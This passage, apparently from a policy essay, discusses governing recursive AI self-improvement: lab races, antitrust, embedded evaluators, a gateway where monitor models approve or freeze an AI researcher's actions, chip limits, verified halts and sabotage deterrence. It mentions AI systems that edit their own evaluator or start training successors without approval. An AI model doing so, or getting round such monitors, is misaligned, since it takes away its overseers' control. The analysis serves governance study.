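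The promise for a clear leader is well suited to preserving a balance, because the company would use its lead to work on safety while its rivals caught up. But the promise does not apply when two companies are nearly level, as they were in late 2026, or when a leader is unsure how far behind the others are. Anthropic says that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, and that it remains free to pause when the promise does not apply.

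Gan shows how a leader that slows down alone can increase the danger. In his model, limiting the leader's monthly risk lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up at that stage. His numbers are illustrative and assume that the follower learns less from its safety research than the leader does. The result would be weaker if the follower were as careful as the leader.

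OpenAI has proposed common rules as the solution. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared measurements, incident reporting and compatible national and international standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with a safety check at each limit. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not say where the limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

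Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on such limits privately. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to train or release fewer models could look like an agreement to restrict output. A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

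The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Public support is weak evidence of an agreement, since companies can reach the same view independently. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

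Altman's view is more persuasive for sharing safety methods than for agreeing on a pace. Competitors can often defend exchanging techniques for monitoring models, but agreeing on a date for the next training run is much harder to defend. A government could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, and companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a rule.

### Letting outsiders see the lead

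Any rule about relative speed needs someone who can see inside several companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

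As an assessor inside both companies, METR could compare the models they use only internally and warn if one had pulled far ahead. Neither announcement describes this role. METR could take it on only if both companies let it combine what it learns from each and trusted it not to pass one company's methods to the other.

The companies still control much of what assessors can tell the public, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) also notes METR's close ties to the industry it monitors. METR published its findings about two weeks before a planned share offering intended to value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. Investors and rivals had a stake in what the public version contained, though none of this shows that the findings were wrong.

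*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes a design that would give outsiders the power to intervene as well as access. An AI that does research could act only through a gateway, which is software that records every action and can stop any of them. A monitor model from the same developer would check everything, because only a similarly capable model could do so. A monitor from another company would have to approve all non-routine actions, such as a change to the training process, and would report to an external panel. Any monitor could freeze the work, but only a person on that panel could restart it.

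The design addresses both shared blind spots and the delays that made the DeepMind agents' complaints useless. Ginns and colleagues tested it on paper against five imagined incidents and judged that it would stop three before they took effect. A leading company would have to let a competitor's model inspect its most valuable research, and might refuse unless the law required it.

State laws so far require much less. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California and New York. *New York RAISE Act* (the news site The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main duties.

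| State | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. None of the three state laws limits how fast a developer may advance or how large its lead may become. They make the lead only slightly easier to see. Companies report incidents after they happen, and a company can open a dangerous lead without an incident. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they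 find in models used only internally, which comes closer to what a rival or government would need to know. Penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the heaviest AI users on OpenAI's research staff each use that much worth of AI in under five months at public prices.

### Where to draw the line

Even a regulator with full access would need to know what to look for. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. It has started a project with an $875,000 grant to develop some. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* lists the project's aims, including actionable risk thresholds and procedures for raising the alarm about systems that modify their own behaviour.

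In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, looks for what separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and for the configurations that call for stronger safeguards. A line based on configuration would depend on how a developer has set up its system, such as whether the AI can edit its own evaluator or start training a successor without approval.

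A line based on configuration has an advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed tests, because an inspector can check permissions before any acceleration occurs but can measure a doubled pace only afterwards. However, configuration reveals little about how strong the acceleration is. The Hyperagents experiments would cross a line drawn at editable improvers, although their gains soon levelled off. A large company where people approve every step might stay below the line while moving much faster. A regulator could therefore use configuration to decide whom to watch and speed to decide when to intervene.

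### Sharing improvements or keeping them secret

A government could help rivals keep up instead of slowing the leader. It might fund public research, or require the leader to license its methods or sell rivals access to its best model. These measures all increase diffusion, but a company can reduce it through secrecy, by withholding its research or improving its security.

Sharing narrows gaps but can speed everyone up. Burtsev's network model can show when one effect occurs without the other. Suppose two companies have the same R, and each also gains s for every unit the other gains. In each cycle, their combined gain is multiplied by R + s, and the difference between their gains is multiplied by R − s.

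| R of each company | s | Difference multiplied by | Combined gain multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

When R is 0.8, moderate sharing is close to harmless. It closes the gap faster, and progress does not amplify itself until s passes 0.2. When R is 1.1, the leader pulls away unless companies share enough to stop it, but that much sharing makes the group as a whole accelerate at 1.2 or more per cycle. Sharing is therefore much safer before companies can amplify their own gains. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that R is just under 0.6 suggests there may still be time to share before then.

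People who mainly fear that one company or state will dominate should accept some acceleration to keep rivals close to the leader, while those who mainly fear that developers will lose control of their systems should prefer that the whole group move more slowly, even if the gap is larger. Anthropic's redactions make sense if loss of control is the main worry, but they also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

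Developers can reduce the trade-off by choosing what to share. A better way to detect deception, for example, helps a rival run its systems safely without necessarily making them much more capable. The distinction between safety and capability is imperfect, because a tool for finding out why a model failed can also help its developer improve it. Safety research may also help a mutual pause last longer. In Gan's example, the pause can hold for about 19 months, or 25.5 if both sides make a verified promise to do more of this research.

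### Limits on computing power

Limiting how many chips any one actor may use would slow its growth and reduce how many AI workers it could run. It would slow research even if thinking can replace experiments, because the AIs doing the research also need chips. But the effect is less than proportional. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling a developer's research chips doubles its speed, so halving the leader's chips would slow it by about 29 per cent.

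Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit on chips. If they triple what each chip can do every year, a developer with the same chips can do nine times as much after two years. Limiting each actor's share of the world's chips avoids part of this problem, since everyone benefits from general progress. It still fails if one actor's algorithms are much better. A company with 20 per cent of the chips can match everyone else combined if it gets four times as much from each chip as they do. At a threefold yearly improvement, that takes a lead of about 15 months in algorithms. At the tenfold yearly improvement in one newer estimate, it takes about seven months.

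*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tools that could help enforce such a limit, although their purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would keep inventories of advanced chips, monitor shipments and require features that reveal a chip's location. They could use the same inventories to cap the largest holder, which would slow the leader, or to deny chips to a competing state, which would slow the follower and widen the lead.

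### Agreements to halt

A mutual halt would nearly stop both sides' capability growth and keep the gap between them where it is. Ginns and colleagues point out that this works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction takes part and others can verify it. They see no sign of such an agreement.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes in detail what one might look like. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only in audited clusters. Both sides also make their research transparent.

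The halt would need to last 60 months, far longer than Gan's example supports even if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. Plan A might do better if it also froze the number of chips, since a growing stock of chips lets a cheat catch up ever faster. Such a freeze would be a much larger sacrifice, because the same chips serve ordinary customers.

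In Gan's model, keeping rivals level also makes an agreement between them harder to maintain, because the leader has less time to notice a secret advance and respond. In the example, the agreement holds if a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. A follower that is six months behind and has fewer chips would need 12 months. With as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With the other payoffs unchanged, the cost of monitoring would then have to fall by more than a third for the agreement to hold even at the start.

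Equal rivals therefore check each other well in open competition, but have little warning if one breaks a promise to stop. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can still hold if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage. Stronger defences make that condition easier to meet, so they are a useful addition to any halt.

Verification would also have to cover more than large training runs. Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and electricity use, but they would have much more trouble noticing an existing model rewriting its scaffold on a few chips. During a halt, such edits might be the main way left to advance. An agreement that left them out would allow the fastest kind of self-improvement to continue, so inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

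### The threat to disable a rival's project

Without an agreement, states might restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state that tries to dominate through AI endangers the others whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. The others therefore have a strong reason to disable the project first, through anything from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a physical attack on a data centre, and a state that foresees this won't try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy.

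This kind of deterrence can work even when one state has a large lead in AI. A state far behind could still restrain the leader as long as it could attack the leader's data centres or the power lines that supply them, much as Hobbes thought the weakest person could kill the strongest by a secret plot. The states must remain roughly equally vulnerable, which would no longer be true if the leader's AI became good enough to protect those sites or disabled its rivals' means of attack.

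Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come earlier, in response to research that looks much like ordinary commercial work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states communicate clearly how they would escalate and allow some transparency into data centres. Those steps would help, but the threshold for sabotage would still be hard to define. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic revised its definition of dramatic acceleration twice between February and July 2026. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside whether a rival had crossed the threshold, and an error could start a war.

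Sabotage also delays a project only for a limited time. Suppose a project gains a month on its rivals every month, and an attack sets it back by three. Its rivals would need a successful attack every three months just to stop the lead from growing, while the project moved copies of its AI elsewhere and improved its security. Defenders of sabotage as a deterrent can reply that it only has to make an attempt at dominance look like a poor use of resources, which does not require endless attacks. That reply is stronger for projects that need a few enormous data centres than for software improvements that can continue on whatever chips survive.

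The threat could provoke the race it is meant to prevent. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its work, spread it across many sites and move quickly through the period when it is vulnerable. Its rivals have reason to strike before that period ends, as in any commitment problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Placing them there makes the threat more believable, but leaders could also more easily order an attack on doubtful evidence.

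Sabotage may work better as the penalty for breaking an agreement than as a substitute for one. An agreement sets a limit that both sides have accepted and provides inspectors who can show that one side has broken it. The penalty could also give the other side more time. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats two years into a pause catches up in 5.7 months, but the agreement holds only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. An attack that set the follower back by two months would raise the time to 7.7 months. This gain depends on the attack succeeding, and the information from inspections that shows each side where to strike would be equally useful to a state that had decided to break the agreement itself.
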